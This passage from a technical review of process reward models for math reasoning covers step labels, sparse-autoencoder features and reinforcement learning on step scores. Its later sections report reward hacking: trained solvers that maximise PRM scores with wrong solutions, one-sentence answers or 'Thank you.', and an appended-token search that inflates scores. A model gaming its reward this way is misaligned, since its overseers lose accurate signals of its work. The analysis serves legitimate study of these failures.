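Their SAEs are also not very sparse. About 3,600 features were active at once in the layer of the Math-Shepherd PRM for which they give figures, compared with 60 in Dontsov and colleagues' SAEs. With so many active features, each one is less likely to have a clear meaning.

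Some of the labels may also be wrong. The 2025 version of the paper has an appendix with two more examples of supposed reward hacking, but both solutions are correct as printed. One correctly finds that the foci are 2√5 apart for a hyperbola that passes through (4, 7) and has asymptotes with slopes 2 and −2 that cross at (5, 7). According to the appendix, its first step calls the asymptotes perpendicular, but it does not. The other solution is described as missing a minus sign that is there. These may be mistakes in preparing the figure, but if similar mistakes affected the labels, some of the selected features mark correct steps that deserved their scores.

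### Reasoning features that track words or completeness

Research on ordinary language models gives more reason to doubt features found by comparing two groups of text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, George Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied six open models, none of them a PRM. In each setup, they took the 100 features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then added a few words that activate each feature to ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, counting weak effects. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

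For each of 248 features that passed this test, another language model tried to write ordinary text that activated the feature and to reword real reasoning so that it didn't. The model judged none of them to be genuine reasoning features. This was a strict standard, because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also gave the final verdict. George Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could still be spread across many features.

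They also give a mathematical reason why SAEs tend to find cues. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue of size 1, such as the word "Wait", and reasoning content of the same total size that varies over 100 directions. Each of those directions then has a typical size of 0.1. For perpendicular directions, a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ shrinks every entry by $\lambda/2$ and sets smaller ones to zero:

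$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(h_i)\,\max\big(|h_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size, while the reasoning content keeps about 1%. An SAE could therefore yield mostly surface features even if the network also represented the reasoning. The same may be true of SAEs trained on a PRM, so finding few mathematical features among those fifty doesn't show that the PRM ignores the mathematics.

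A feature can also track whether a solution is finished. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on the representations of these solutions in Llama-3.1-8B, which is also not a PRM. Some features separated the two groups cleanly. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and a simple classifier that counts words and phrases could also tell the groups apart.

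They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one. The AUC was 0.83 using the word counts and 0.70 using only length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning passage, though the 0.70 is imprecise, with a spread of 0.20. An SAE trained on general text did not separate the groups at all. Ruike Song and colleagues could similarly test how well length and layout predict which steps are overrated.

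### Comparison with the input experiments

On ordinary solutions, rewording barely changes the Qwen PRM's scores. Consistent with this, the model's early layers contain almost nothing that predicts the scores. Shallow cues can still have some influence, but the scores can't depend mostly on them.

No matching experiment has been done on the text of reasoning models' output. The rewording tests used solutions from ProcessBench and left their layout largely alone, so they don't test the claim about whitespace and Unicode characters. One could test it without an SAE by removing the unusual spacing and characters from a reasoning model's candidate steps and having the PRM score them again. If guidance then started to help, formatting would be the likely cause of the failure, but if it still didn't, self-correction would be the more plausible explanation.

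The finding that a PRM can do about as well with equations alone is about what a PRM needs, so word or layout features in the Qwen PRM can neither confirm nor contradict it.

The gains from neutralising features and the finding that restatements can raise a solution's score both show that something other than correctness affects the score. It is unknown whether the same features are responsible for both. One could test this by adding restatements to a solution and measuring whether the features that Ruike Song and colleagues selected become more active.

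*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a general-purpose reward model, which computes its score from the autoencoder's features. Each feature's contribution to the score is therefore known exactly, but someone still has to determine what the feature responds to.

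## How training labels shape the score

A feature influences a PRM's score when it helps predict the step labels in the training data. Some of the tendencies observed in PRMs in experiments may therefore come from the labels rather than from anything general about scoring steps. We start with rollout labels because simple arithmetic shows how often they are wrong.

### Rollout labels for wrong and right steps

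Let $p$ be the chance that the completer reaches the right answer from a given step. With $n$ completions, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this to three steps, with eight completions and invented success rates. Two steps come from the flawed baker solution, where the completer sometimes corrects the wrong subtraction. The third is a sound first step on a competition problem that the completer rarely solves.

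| Step | Correct? | Success rate | Chance of a hard label of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 − 42 = 24 | No | 25% | 90% |
| 24 ÷ 6 = 4 | True, but built on the error | 2% | 15% |
| Opening step of a hard problem | Yes | 5% | 34% |

The labels usually mark the false subtraction as correct and the sound opening as wrong. They also misplace the baker's error. The first 0 falls on the division 77% of the time and on the subtraction only 10%. In the other 13%, both steps get a 1, so the labels show no error. *SCAN* (2025) reports that real rollout data also contains solutions that pass as correct despite an error, and errors that the labels locate only roughly.

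More completions would not solve this. With 64 of them, the sound opening gets a 1 in 96% of cases, but the division now gets a 1 in 73% of cases and the subtraction almost always does. Soft labels converge to $p$ as completions increase, but $p$ doesn't measure correctness either. Completions also take a lot of compute. Zhaohui Yang and colleagues spent about 23,000 GPU-hours labeling nearly a million steps with eight completions each. They add that labels are noisier when solvers reflect on their work and correct it, because a wrong step then leads to a right answer more often.

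It is unclear what to do with steps from which only one or two completions succeed. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of successes that a step needed to count as correct. Their PRMs got worse as they raised it, so they recommend accepting any success. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds instead that such steps behave like wrong steps with flipped labels. Its analysis lets $q$ be the true probability that a step is correct and $\eta$ the chance that noise has flipped its label. For a PRM that already has the best parameters, the average squared training gradient from the step is proportional to

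$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta.$$

If the step is clearly right or wrong, $q(1-q)$ is close to zero, so the PRM would stay the same without noise, but noise leaves $\eta$, so even the clearest steps keep changing the parameters.

The two findings are compatible if the doubtful steps are a mixture of recovered errors and sound steps on hard problems. Giving them all the same label, whether correct or wrong, would then mislabel one of the groups, so leaving them out may be better. Another option is to revise the labels during training, using the PRM's own confidence. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses this as the second stage of a two-stage method for reducing label noise. The full method raised the average F1 score for judging steps by up to 27 points over training on the noisy labels.

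### Rollouts, a model judge and human labelers

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on labels from each source. Their own rollout labels and the judge's labels cover the same 860,000 solutions. The table shows average best-of-8 accuracy on seven test sets and the F1 score on ProcessBench. Its last two columns cover only ProcessBench's OlympiadBench problems. They show the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM found the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions it accepted.

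| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Rollouts (new) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The new rollout labels gave the best result on best-of-8, but the rollout PRM led the human-label PRM by only one point, and about two-thirds of that lead came from 13 problems in Minerva Math. None of the four PRMs beat a majority vote over the eight solutions, which scored 66.2. The human labels were far better for locating errors, and their 16-point lead on ProcessBench is much stronger evidence of a difference between the labels.

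On the olympiad problems, the Math-Shepherd version of the two rollout PRMs accepts nearly everything, while the other rejects most of the correct solutions. Those rejections would be expected if sound steps on hard problems were often labeled 0 in training. Rollout labels thus do not make PRMs uniformly lenient or strict. Their effect probably depends on the completer and on how hard the problems are for it.

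Only the comparison between the new rollouts and the judge holds the solutions constant. Even in that comparison, the judge had 72 billion parameters and some of the completers had 7 billion, so the judge's labels may be better partly because it is a stronger model. The human labels are for different solutions, and PRM800K's labelers mostly stopped at the first wrong step, which is also the step that models have to find in ProcessBench. However, PRM800K covers only MATH, and the PRM trained on it still did best on the two harder parts of ProcessBench.

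### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues trained a PRM on only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error. It was clearly better at locating errors than a PRM trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels, with 40% of the data. Filtering by agreement therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but this experiment does not show that adding rollouts to a judge makes the PRM more accurate. The three PRMs hardly differed on best-of-8.

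Filtering also made hard rollout labels substantially better than soft ones. The two had given similar results on the full set of three million solutions, half of which the filter removed. Zhang and colleagues point out that soft labels give many entirely correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the boundary the PRM is supposed to learn.

The filtered, hard-label approach produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model used in many of the experiments on wording and features. It scores 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Its strong response to false assumptions may be due to the filtering.

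### Drifting toward the final answer

A PRM can also unintentionally become an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues located the lowest step score in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For the Math-Shepherd PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and two versions of EurusPRM, it fell on the final step more than 40% of the time. That step usually contains the answer, so a solution score based on the minimum step score often depends on the answer alone. The share was much lower for the two Qwen PRMs.

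Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that developers tune PRMs to do well on best-of-N. But they compare finished PRMs, not the same PRM before and after tuning. The labels are a simpler explanation, at least for PRMs trained on rollouts. Nothing is left to complete after the final step, so its rollout label only records whether the answer is right. At every earlier step, the PRM has to predict how a completer would continue.

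This also explains why the best way to combine step scores into a solution score differs between PRMs. Suppose a solver works through a hard problem, and the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1 over three correct steps. The product of these values is 0.4 and the minimum is 0.5, but the last value is 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

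Jia and colleagues produced the drift without using rollouts. They trained a PRM to estimate, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. The only label was whether the final answer was right, and they compared it with the highest $p_t$ in the solution. The PRM soon gave meaningful estimates only at the last step and a trivial value at every other step. Training did not require meaningful earlier estimates, because the last estimate is based on the whole solution and can match the label by itself.

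Their remedy replaces the maximum with a weighted sum,

$$\sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

With estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The most likely error still gets most of the weight, but the earlier estimates also affect the result. A very small $\alpha$ gives nearly the maximum estimate, and a very large one gives nearly the plain average.

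### Right answers reached by invalid jumps

Labels based on final answers are least informative when a solver gets the right answer by bad reasoning. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. When each solution counts equally, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd's answer-based labels found the first wrong step in about 4% of them. The same model trained on PRM800K found it in 33%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found it in 56%. (Zhang and colleagues report 3.8%, 38.2% and 53.9% because their averages give seven GSM8K solutions a quarter of the weight.) Best-of-N evaluation does not reveal this weakness, since it counts a flawed solution with the right answer as a success.

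*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how solvers reach right answers this way. Annotators sorted 131 flaws in the work of a 4-billion-parameter solver into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Another 21 were "miracle steps", where the correct expression appears without any valid derivation. In one example, the solver must find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tries two guesses, which fail, then writes down the correct pair, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, without giving a reason for choosing it, and checks only $n = 1$.

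The solver may have remembered the answer. Mang and colleagues asked it to answer without showing any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. If this comparison used the 21 annotated cases, the difference is about four cases. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation.

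Memorization would be especially bad for rollout labels. Suppose a completer recalls the answer 30% of the time, whatever the solution has established. Then, with eight rollouts per step, even a meaningless step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. Nobody seems to have measured how many labels in existing datasets have this problem.

In a test of whether models could detect flawed solutions with correct answers, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B reached an F1 score of 0.38. The cutoff that worked best for it was its maximum score, which suggests that it gave many flawed solutions nearly full marks. A general-purpose model with a list of the flaw types in its prompt reached 0.55. Mang and colleagues' reward model, which grades each solution against a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in advance for that problem, reached 0.69. The rubric can require, for example, an explicit link between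 two results. The PRM lacked this information, so the comparison doesn't show that PRMs in general can't learn to detect these flaws.

Training a solver on the rubric scores instead of on final answers cut its miracle steps from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed. Gemini also classified these flaws, though its judgments agreed well with human ones (F1 of 0.90). Stronger solvers also produce flawed solutions. On problems chosen because the small solver had reached the right answer only by flawed reasoning, GPT-5's solutions were flawed in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini's in 12 of 25.

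### Too much credit for plausible steps

Human labels can also bias a PRM when most of them mark steps as correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, by Aakriti Agrawal and colleagues, reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are. A single bad step makes a solution wrong, so wrong solutions still contain many correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues argue that ordinary training on such imbalanced labels teaches a PRM to give high scores to any step that looks plausible.

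Their remedy trains the model on pairs of candidate steps that follow the same preceding steps, and rewards it only for scoring the better candidate higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, they used later steps from the same solution as bad candidates. After 5 × 12 = 60, for example, the good candidate is 60 − 42 = 18 and the bad one is 18 ÷ 6 = 3. The division is correct, but no earlier step has produced the 18, much like a miracle step. This method will sometimes penalize a sound step, because independent steps can come in either order.

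The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench. The setup in the last row adds the later-step pairs and moves from easy pairs to hard ones.

| Training | Faulty steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Full method | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

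The second row doesn't fit the proposed diagnosis well. Paired data contain one bad step for every good one, yet ordinary training on them barely reduced the bias. Comparing candidates directly did reduce it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned from filtered rollout labels, not PRM800K, so PRM800K's imbalance cannot be the direct cause of its leniency. Its own data may have a similar imbalance, but the paper doesn't measure that. Some PRMs also aren't lenient. In the same paper, the generative GenPRM-7B recognizes 74% of faulty steps but only 52% of correct ones.

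Scores rose for the types of error that the new pairs cover. The score for circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0 and the score for missing conditions from 57.7 to 62.4, while the score for contradictions stayed at about 67. A PRM can evidently learn to penalize unsupported steps if its training data contain them.

The PRM's average F1 score on ProcessBench fell from about 73.0 to 72.3, although the paper claims an overall gain. On the MATH problems, the PRM located more errors (72.6% instead of 67.0%) but accepted fewer correct solutions (82.0% instead of 91.1%).

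Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade, because false positives put a ceiling on best-of-N while false negatives only mean that more samples are needed. Their proof covers each kind of mistake in the absence of the other. If a fraction $p$ of solutions is right, and the PRM accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong solutions and rejects a fraction $b$ of right ones, then for large N the accuracy approaches

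$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

When $a$ is above zero, a larger $b$ lowers the ceiling as well as requiring extra samples. If half the solutions are right and the table's step-level rates are used as solution-level rates, the ceiling rises from 58% to 65%, so the trade is still worthwhile in this example. The ceiling would reach 68% if the PRM rejected no correct solutions.

### A preference for short solutions

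Ma and colleagues noticed that greedy search with their PRMs tended to produce solutions with fewer steps, although their tree search had no length preference. They tentatively attribute this to "insufficient exploitation" in the search and leave it for later work. Presumably they mean that the search did not revisit longer paths often enough to estimate their value well.

Even with perfect estimates, the labels could favor short solutions, because each extra step is another chance for error. If each remaining step succeeds 90% of the time, a state one step from the answer has a value of 0.90, and a state seven steps away has a value of 0.48. The gap of 0.42 is well below the 0.7 that Ma and colleagues required for a training pair, so errors at this rate would rarely teach the PRM anything about length.

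The search's depth limit of eight steps is a stronger candidate for the cause of the preference for short solutions. A sound plan that needs nine steps cannot reach its answer within the limit. If the search counts this as a failure, the plan's value is close to zero, and it can form a pair with any shorter plan that succeeds. Rerunning the search with a limit of sixteen would test this, since the preference should weaken if the limit caused it.

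This preference concerns the number of steps. In the *CoLD* experiments, lengthening a single step raised its score, so one PRM can have both biases and would then favor a few long steps over many short ones.

### Labels from proof checkers and logic solvers

A formal checker avoids guessing from the final answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, describe FoVer, a method that labels formal reasoning with two such programs. One is Z3, which decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Suppose the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and a solver writes two steps:

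1. From A → B and A, conclude B.
2. From B and A → B, conclude C.

For each step, Z3 checks whether the cited statements can all be true while the conclusion is false. The first step cites A → B and A to conclude B. They cannot both be true if B is false, so the conclusion follows. The second step cites B and A → B to conclude C. Both can be true while C is false, so the conclusion does not follow. The step should have cited B → C instead of A → B. C does follow from the three premises together, so a label that only recorded whether the conclusion was true would not show the error.

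The other program, Isabelle, checks formal proofs of answers to word problems. It normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues run it once per step and have it assume that all the other steps are correct. In the flawed baker solution, the subtraction would fail and the division would pass. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' Lean labels would mark both as incorrect. Two PRMs trained on exact labels can therefore learn opposite responses to a step that inherits an error.

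FoVer's dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on it and tested them on ordinary written mathematics. The best-of-7 rows show accuracy on up to 250 problems per test set. The last row shows the percentage of the time that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one.

| Test | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
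|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-7 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| MATH, best-of-7 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| AQuA, best-of-7 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| AIME, best-of-7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| ProcessBench, steps ranked correctly | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |

Training on formal steps improved the ranking of written steps by about ten points for both models. The gains in best-of-7 were small, averaging 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen, and most of Llama's gain came from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

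However, the comparison is with language models that had no PRM training, so some of the improvement may come from training on step labels, whatever their source. Kamoi and colleagues compare FoVer with PRMs trained on human and rollout labels only outside mathematics, on tasks such as language inference and word sorting. The PRM trained on PDDL planning data had weak mathematics results, which also suggests that formal training data can't always replace written solutions.

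Subject matter seems to affect the transfer. With Llama, training on the logic problems alone slightly lowered GSM8K accuracy, to 86.8%, while training on the Isabelle proofs alone, which concern word problems like those in GSM8K, raised it to 90.4%. These two results differ by only about nine problems, so the evidence is weak. For Qwen 3 4B, a newer base model, training on both the logic problems and the proofs lowered GSM8K accuracy from 93.2% to 91.6%.

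Exact labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one solution, the solver divides 245 by 45 and writes 5.44 instead of 5.444…. The rounding is harmless because the problem asks for an integer between 4.2 and 5.44. The untrained Llama gave this step 1.00, but the FoVer version gave it 0.68. Written mathematics often uses such shortcuts, and a PRM trained only on formal steps has no examples of which ones a reader would accept.

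Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid this mismatch by keeping the sentences as input and using the checker, Lean, only for labels. Their PRM scores almost ten points higher on Hard2Verify than the same model trained on PRM800K, which is the best evidence that machine-checked labels can help with ordinary mathematical writing. A comparison with human labels on the same proofs would show how much of that difference comes from Lean.

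*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) replaces the learned PRM with Lean, which checks each step of a formal proof. The result serves directly as the solver's reward, so superficial features of the text cannot raise the score of an invalid step, but the solver must write in Lean.

### Findings that may belong to one kind of label

The result that equations suffice may well depend on the training labels. Ma and colleagues derived their preferences entirely from final answers. A step with the wrong words but the right equation, such as "Add the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 18", leads to the right answer about as often as the correctly worded step, so their labels did little to train a PRM to use the words. A human or a model judge could mark the step wrong because of its explanation. With those labels, removing the thoughts might well lower accuracy.

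Outcome-based labels also seem to explain why the final step carries so much weight and why its score works well as a score for the whole solution. They may also explain some of the sensitivity to step order. Reordering the steps reduced the correlation between score and correctness far more for the Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs than for the Qwen PRM, though these models differ in many ways besides their labels.

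Tolerance of redundant steps is probably more general, because all the common sources of labels encourage it. A completer can still finish the baker's problem after a restatement, and a judge that checks correctness would accept the restatement. Lightman and colleagues counted correct steps that make no progress as positive at test time.

Testing these explanations requires PRMs that differ only in their labels. Zhang and colleagues' rollout and judge PRMs come close, since they share a base model and 860,000 solutions. Scoring the same test solutions with both PRMs, before and after rewording, padding and reordering them, would show which responses change with the labels. No published study appears to have done this.

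## What happens when solvers are trained on step scores

Training a solver on step scores changes what it writes, whereas using a PRM to select among its solutions does not. Lightman and colleagues expected such training to make the solver's reasoning easier to interpret, because process supervision "encourages models to follow a process endorsed by humans". They also considered it safer than rewarding only final answers, which can teach a solver to reach them by faulty means. They tested neither expectation, because they kept the solver fixed and used the PRM only to choose among its solutions.

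*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) rewards a small solver for the share of its steps that are correct, and says this encourages interpretable reasoning with explicit definitions and intermediate calculations.

The argument needs three premises:

1. Training makes the solver write more of whatever raises its step scores.
2. A step's score depends on the explanation a person reads, and is higher when a person would endorse it.
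3. The solver uses the steps it writes to reach its answer.

If all three hold, a reader can follow a trained solver's text to see how it got its answer. The ablations are evidence about whether the score depends on the explanation. Ma and colleagues' PRMs guided a solver about as well when given only the equations, so a PRM can be useful without responding to the explanation.

### Rising rewards without right answers

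In two training runs in *Reward Under Attack*, the PRM's score was the only reward. The solver was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and the problems came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The solver writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and solution $i$ gets the advantage

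$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

When a solver was trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, its reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but it wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

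With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The second failure occurred because Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score as the reward for this PRM. If the opening sentence scores 0.99, a solver that stops there gets a reward of 0.99, and writing more can't raise it. The PRM's high score is correct because the sentence contains no mistake, but the reward didn't require the solver to finish the problem.

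The choice of solver and problems made both runs unusually hard for the PRM. If a solver writes eight solutions per problem and 2% of its solutions are correct, 85% of the groups of eight contain no correct solution. In those groups, even a perfect checker of final answers would have nothing to reward, and a PRM can only rank wrong solutions against each other. The runs show that a solver can exploit these PRMs, but they are weak evidence about training on problems the solver can sometimes solve.

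### How much of the gain was wording

To find out what the Skywork-trained solver had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to 2025 AIME problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The mean score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rewording brought it down to 0.472. The share of the gain that rewording removed is

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} = 43\%.$$

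They attribute this 43% to style. The remaining 57% survived the rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. A pointless calculation or an unjustified assumption also survives a paraphrase, and accuracy hardly improved.

The drop of 0.169 is much larger than the average drop of 0.02 in the Skywork score when PRM-BiasBench reworded ordinary solutions. Both results can be true because ordinary solutions aren't worded to please the PRM, so paraphrasing them just replaces one arbitrary wording with another. Training, however, tries many wordings and keeps those that raise the score. If a few phrases have a large effect, training will find them, and a paraphrase will then usually remove them. Tests on ordinary text measure the average effect of wording, so they don't show how large the effect can become after training.

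The 43% is still a rough figure because Tiwari and colleagues report no control score for reworded solutions from the untrained solver. If rewording also lowered those solutions' scores by 0.02, the style share would be 38%. If it lowered them by 0.10, the share would be only 17%. The PRM-BiasBench result can't settle the size of this drop because it comes from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and the training run used the smaller one.

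The difference in size matters a good deal. Another experiment in the same paper used a gradient-based search to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed AIME solutions. Appending the tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's mean score from 0.24 to 0.95, and they worked almost as well on eight solutions to other problems. They were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same search raised the larger Skywork PRM's mean score only from 0.29 to 0.35. So the rewording test used the PRM that was easiest to exploit with words.

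This search failed completely against the Qwen PRM, although the solver in the training run had learned to exploit it within 100 training steps. The search could only add tokens, so the flawed step remained and kept the minimum step score low, whereas the solver could leave out every step that might be wrong.

### Training runs in which step scores helped

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained larger solvers on about 8,000 problems from MATH and got much better results. Their PRM was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K. They argue that summing rewards, as is usual in reinforcement learning, causes much of the reward hacking, because the solver can raise its total by writing more of any kind of step that scores well. In their runs with summed rewards, steps that discussed how to approach a problem scored higher than steps that solved it. The solver learned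 to discuss problems without solving them, and training collapsed after about 25 steps.

Their remedy concentrates the reward on the worst step. Step $t$ with score $r_t$ gets the reward

$$r_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t,$$

with $T$ set to 0.1. The invented scores of the flawed baker solution, 0.97, 0.35 and 0.93, become 0.002, 0.348 and 0.003. Nearly all of the reward now depends on the false subtraction, and the total is close to the minimum of 0.35.

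With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five test sets rose from 39.5% to 48.3%, without using known answers in the reward. (The paper gives the average as 49.3%, but the five accuracies it lists average 48.3%.) Training on final answers alone also gave 48.3%, but the runs with a PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500.

At step 270, however, the accuracy of the PRM-only run dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. The same happened in every run that used only the PRM. The solver began to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, much like the one-sentence solver in the AIME experiment. Cheng and colleagues point out that the PRM scores each step without access to what follows, so it can't detect that the solution is about to end. Their table reports results for the best checkpoint saved during training, and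 choosing it requires known answers.

Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems kept the training stable and raised the average to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answers alone. Most of that difference comes from one test set, AMC 2023, where the solver got 33 of 40 problems right instead of 24. On the other four sets, the average was 46.0% compared with 45.3%, so the stability is the more convincing benefit.

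Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also let final answers dominate the reward. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, the solver has to maximise $(wx+xy+yz)/(w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2)$ for positive numbers. It assumes without justification that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the maximum is about 0.81. The rest of the solution reads well, and the solution scores 0.736 despite the error.

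Their method subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem, here 0.643, so this solution keeps a bonus of only 0.093. Correct solutions keep their full score. A 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained this way reached 74.9% on MATH500, compared with 69.7% for training on answers alone. Without the subtraction it reached 67.8%, so adding the raw step scores slightly lowered accuracy.

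Besides cleaning up the step scores, the subtraction increases the reward for right solutions relative to wrong ones. Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ be the average scores of right and wrong solutions, and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. Without the subtraction, right solutions have an average lead of $\lambda(\mu_r - \mu_w)$ in the bonus. With it, their lead is $\lambda\mu_r$. The increase, $\lambda\mu_w$, is large because wrong solutions scored 0.56 on average. This conflicts with Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' description of the subtraction as leaving the expected training update unchanged. Some of the seven-point improvement over raw scores may therefore come from the stronger reward for right answers and have little to do with the steps.

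### The same PRM on easier problems

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) is the closest comparison with the AIME experiment because it used the same 1.5-billion-parameter solver and the same Qwen PRM. It trained the solver on MATH, with the product of the step scores as the reward. The solver didn't collapse into one sentence, but it ended up much less accurate than a solver trained on final answers, scoring 31.2% instead of 71.1% on GSM8K and 14.2% instead of 39.8% on MATH500. Using easier problems evidently didn't make the step scores safe to train on.

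A 7-billion-parameter solver did almost as well when trained on PRM scores as when trained on final answers (92.0% and 92.3% on GSM8K, 61.0% and 61.7% on MATH500). It is unclear why the results differed between the two solver sizes. The larger solver may already have solved so many problems that a high score and a right answer usually went together.

The choice of PRM mattered too. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, training on step scores alone gave 36.2% on MATH500, although this PRM is much worse at locating errors. A PRM trained on rollout labels should give an evasive opening a low score on a hard problem, but there is no reason to expect this from a PRM trained to detect mistakes.

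Agrawal and colleagues propose using the PRM only when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group because all the rewards are equal, and 46% of the MATH problems produced such groups before training. When they added this rule to the small solver's training on PRM products, average accuracy on six test sets rose from 10.0% to 26.7%. Almost all of the recovery came from ignoring the PRM when at least one sampled answer was correct.

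The full method also spreads the step scores over the tokens and reaches 27.8%, against 24.8% for ordinary GRPO. The paper reports an improvement of about 20%, and 12% for the larger solver. These figures are averages of relative gains, which small test sets inflate. For example, going from two to three correct AIME answers counts as a 50% gain. The improvement is 3.0 percentage points for the smaller solver and 1.6 for the larger one.

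They argue that their method resists hacking because adding the same amount to every reward for a problem changes nothing. This is true of the rewards the method compares but not of the step scores, because each reward sums the scores of the current step and all later ones. If a stock phrase adds 0.1 to every step's score, the first step's reward rises by 1.0 in a ten-step solution but by only 0.5 in a five-step one, so longer solutions benefit.

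A more useful contribution is a check with a second PRM. On problems that both solvers got right less than 2% of the time, the solver trained on Qwen products scored 0.51 with the Qwen PRM but 0.03 with the Math-Shepherd PRM. The solver trained with the full method scored 0.20 and 0.14. With so few right answers, these scores don't show that either solver reasoned well. But a large gap between the scores from the PRM used in training and those from another PRM is a good warning sign, and checking for it doesn't require known answers.

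### Dense rewards without endorsed steps

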